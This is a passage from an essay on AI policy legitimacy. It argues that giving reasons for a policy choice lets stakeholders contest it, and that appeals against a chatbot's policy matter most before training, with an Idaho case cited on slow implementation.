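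The best reply to the objection is that reasons also give opponents something to attack. The three supporters of a, who would otherwise know only that they had lost, can use the justification to identify reinforcement as the axiom to dispute and show that the organisers' case for b fails without that axiom. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer for a similar point, that having to give reasons disciplines officials and makes review possible.

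This reply is convincing only if a successful objection can change the outcome, which depends a great deal on timing. Pi and colleagues found that institutions could concede relatively quickly when they had a cheap alternative. Replacing b with a takes almost no work while the policy is only a sentence in a document, but after training it may require another training run. Developers who want to take appeals seriously should therefore hear them before they train the model. Winning the appeal may not be enough. Idaho had not fully replaced its system when Pi and colleagues wrote, years after the court order, so stakeholders would need to test the chatbot again after the developer had promised to change it.
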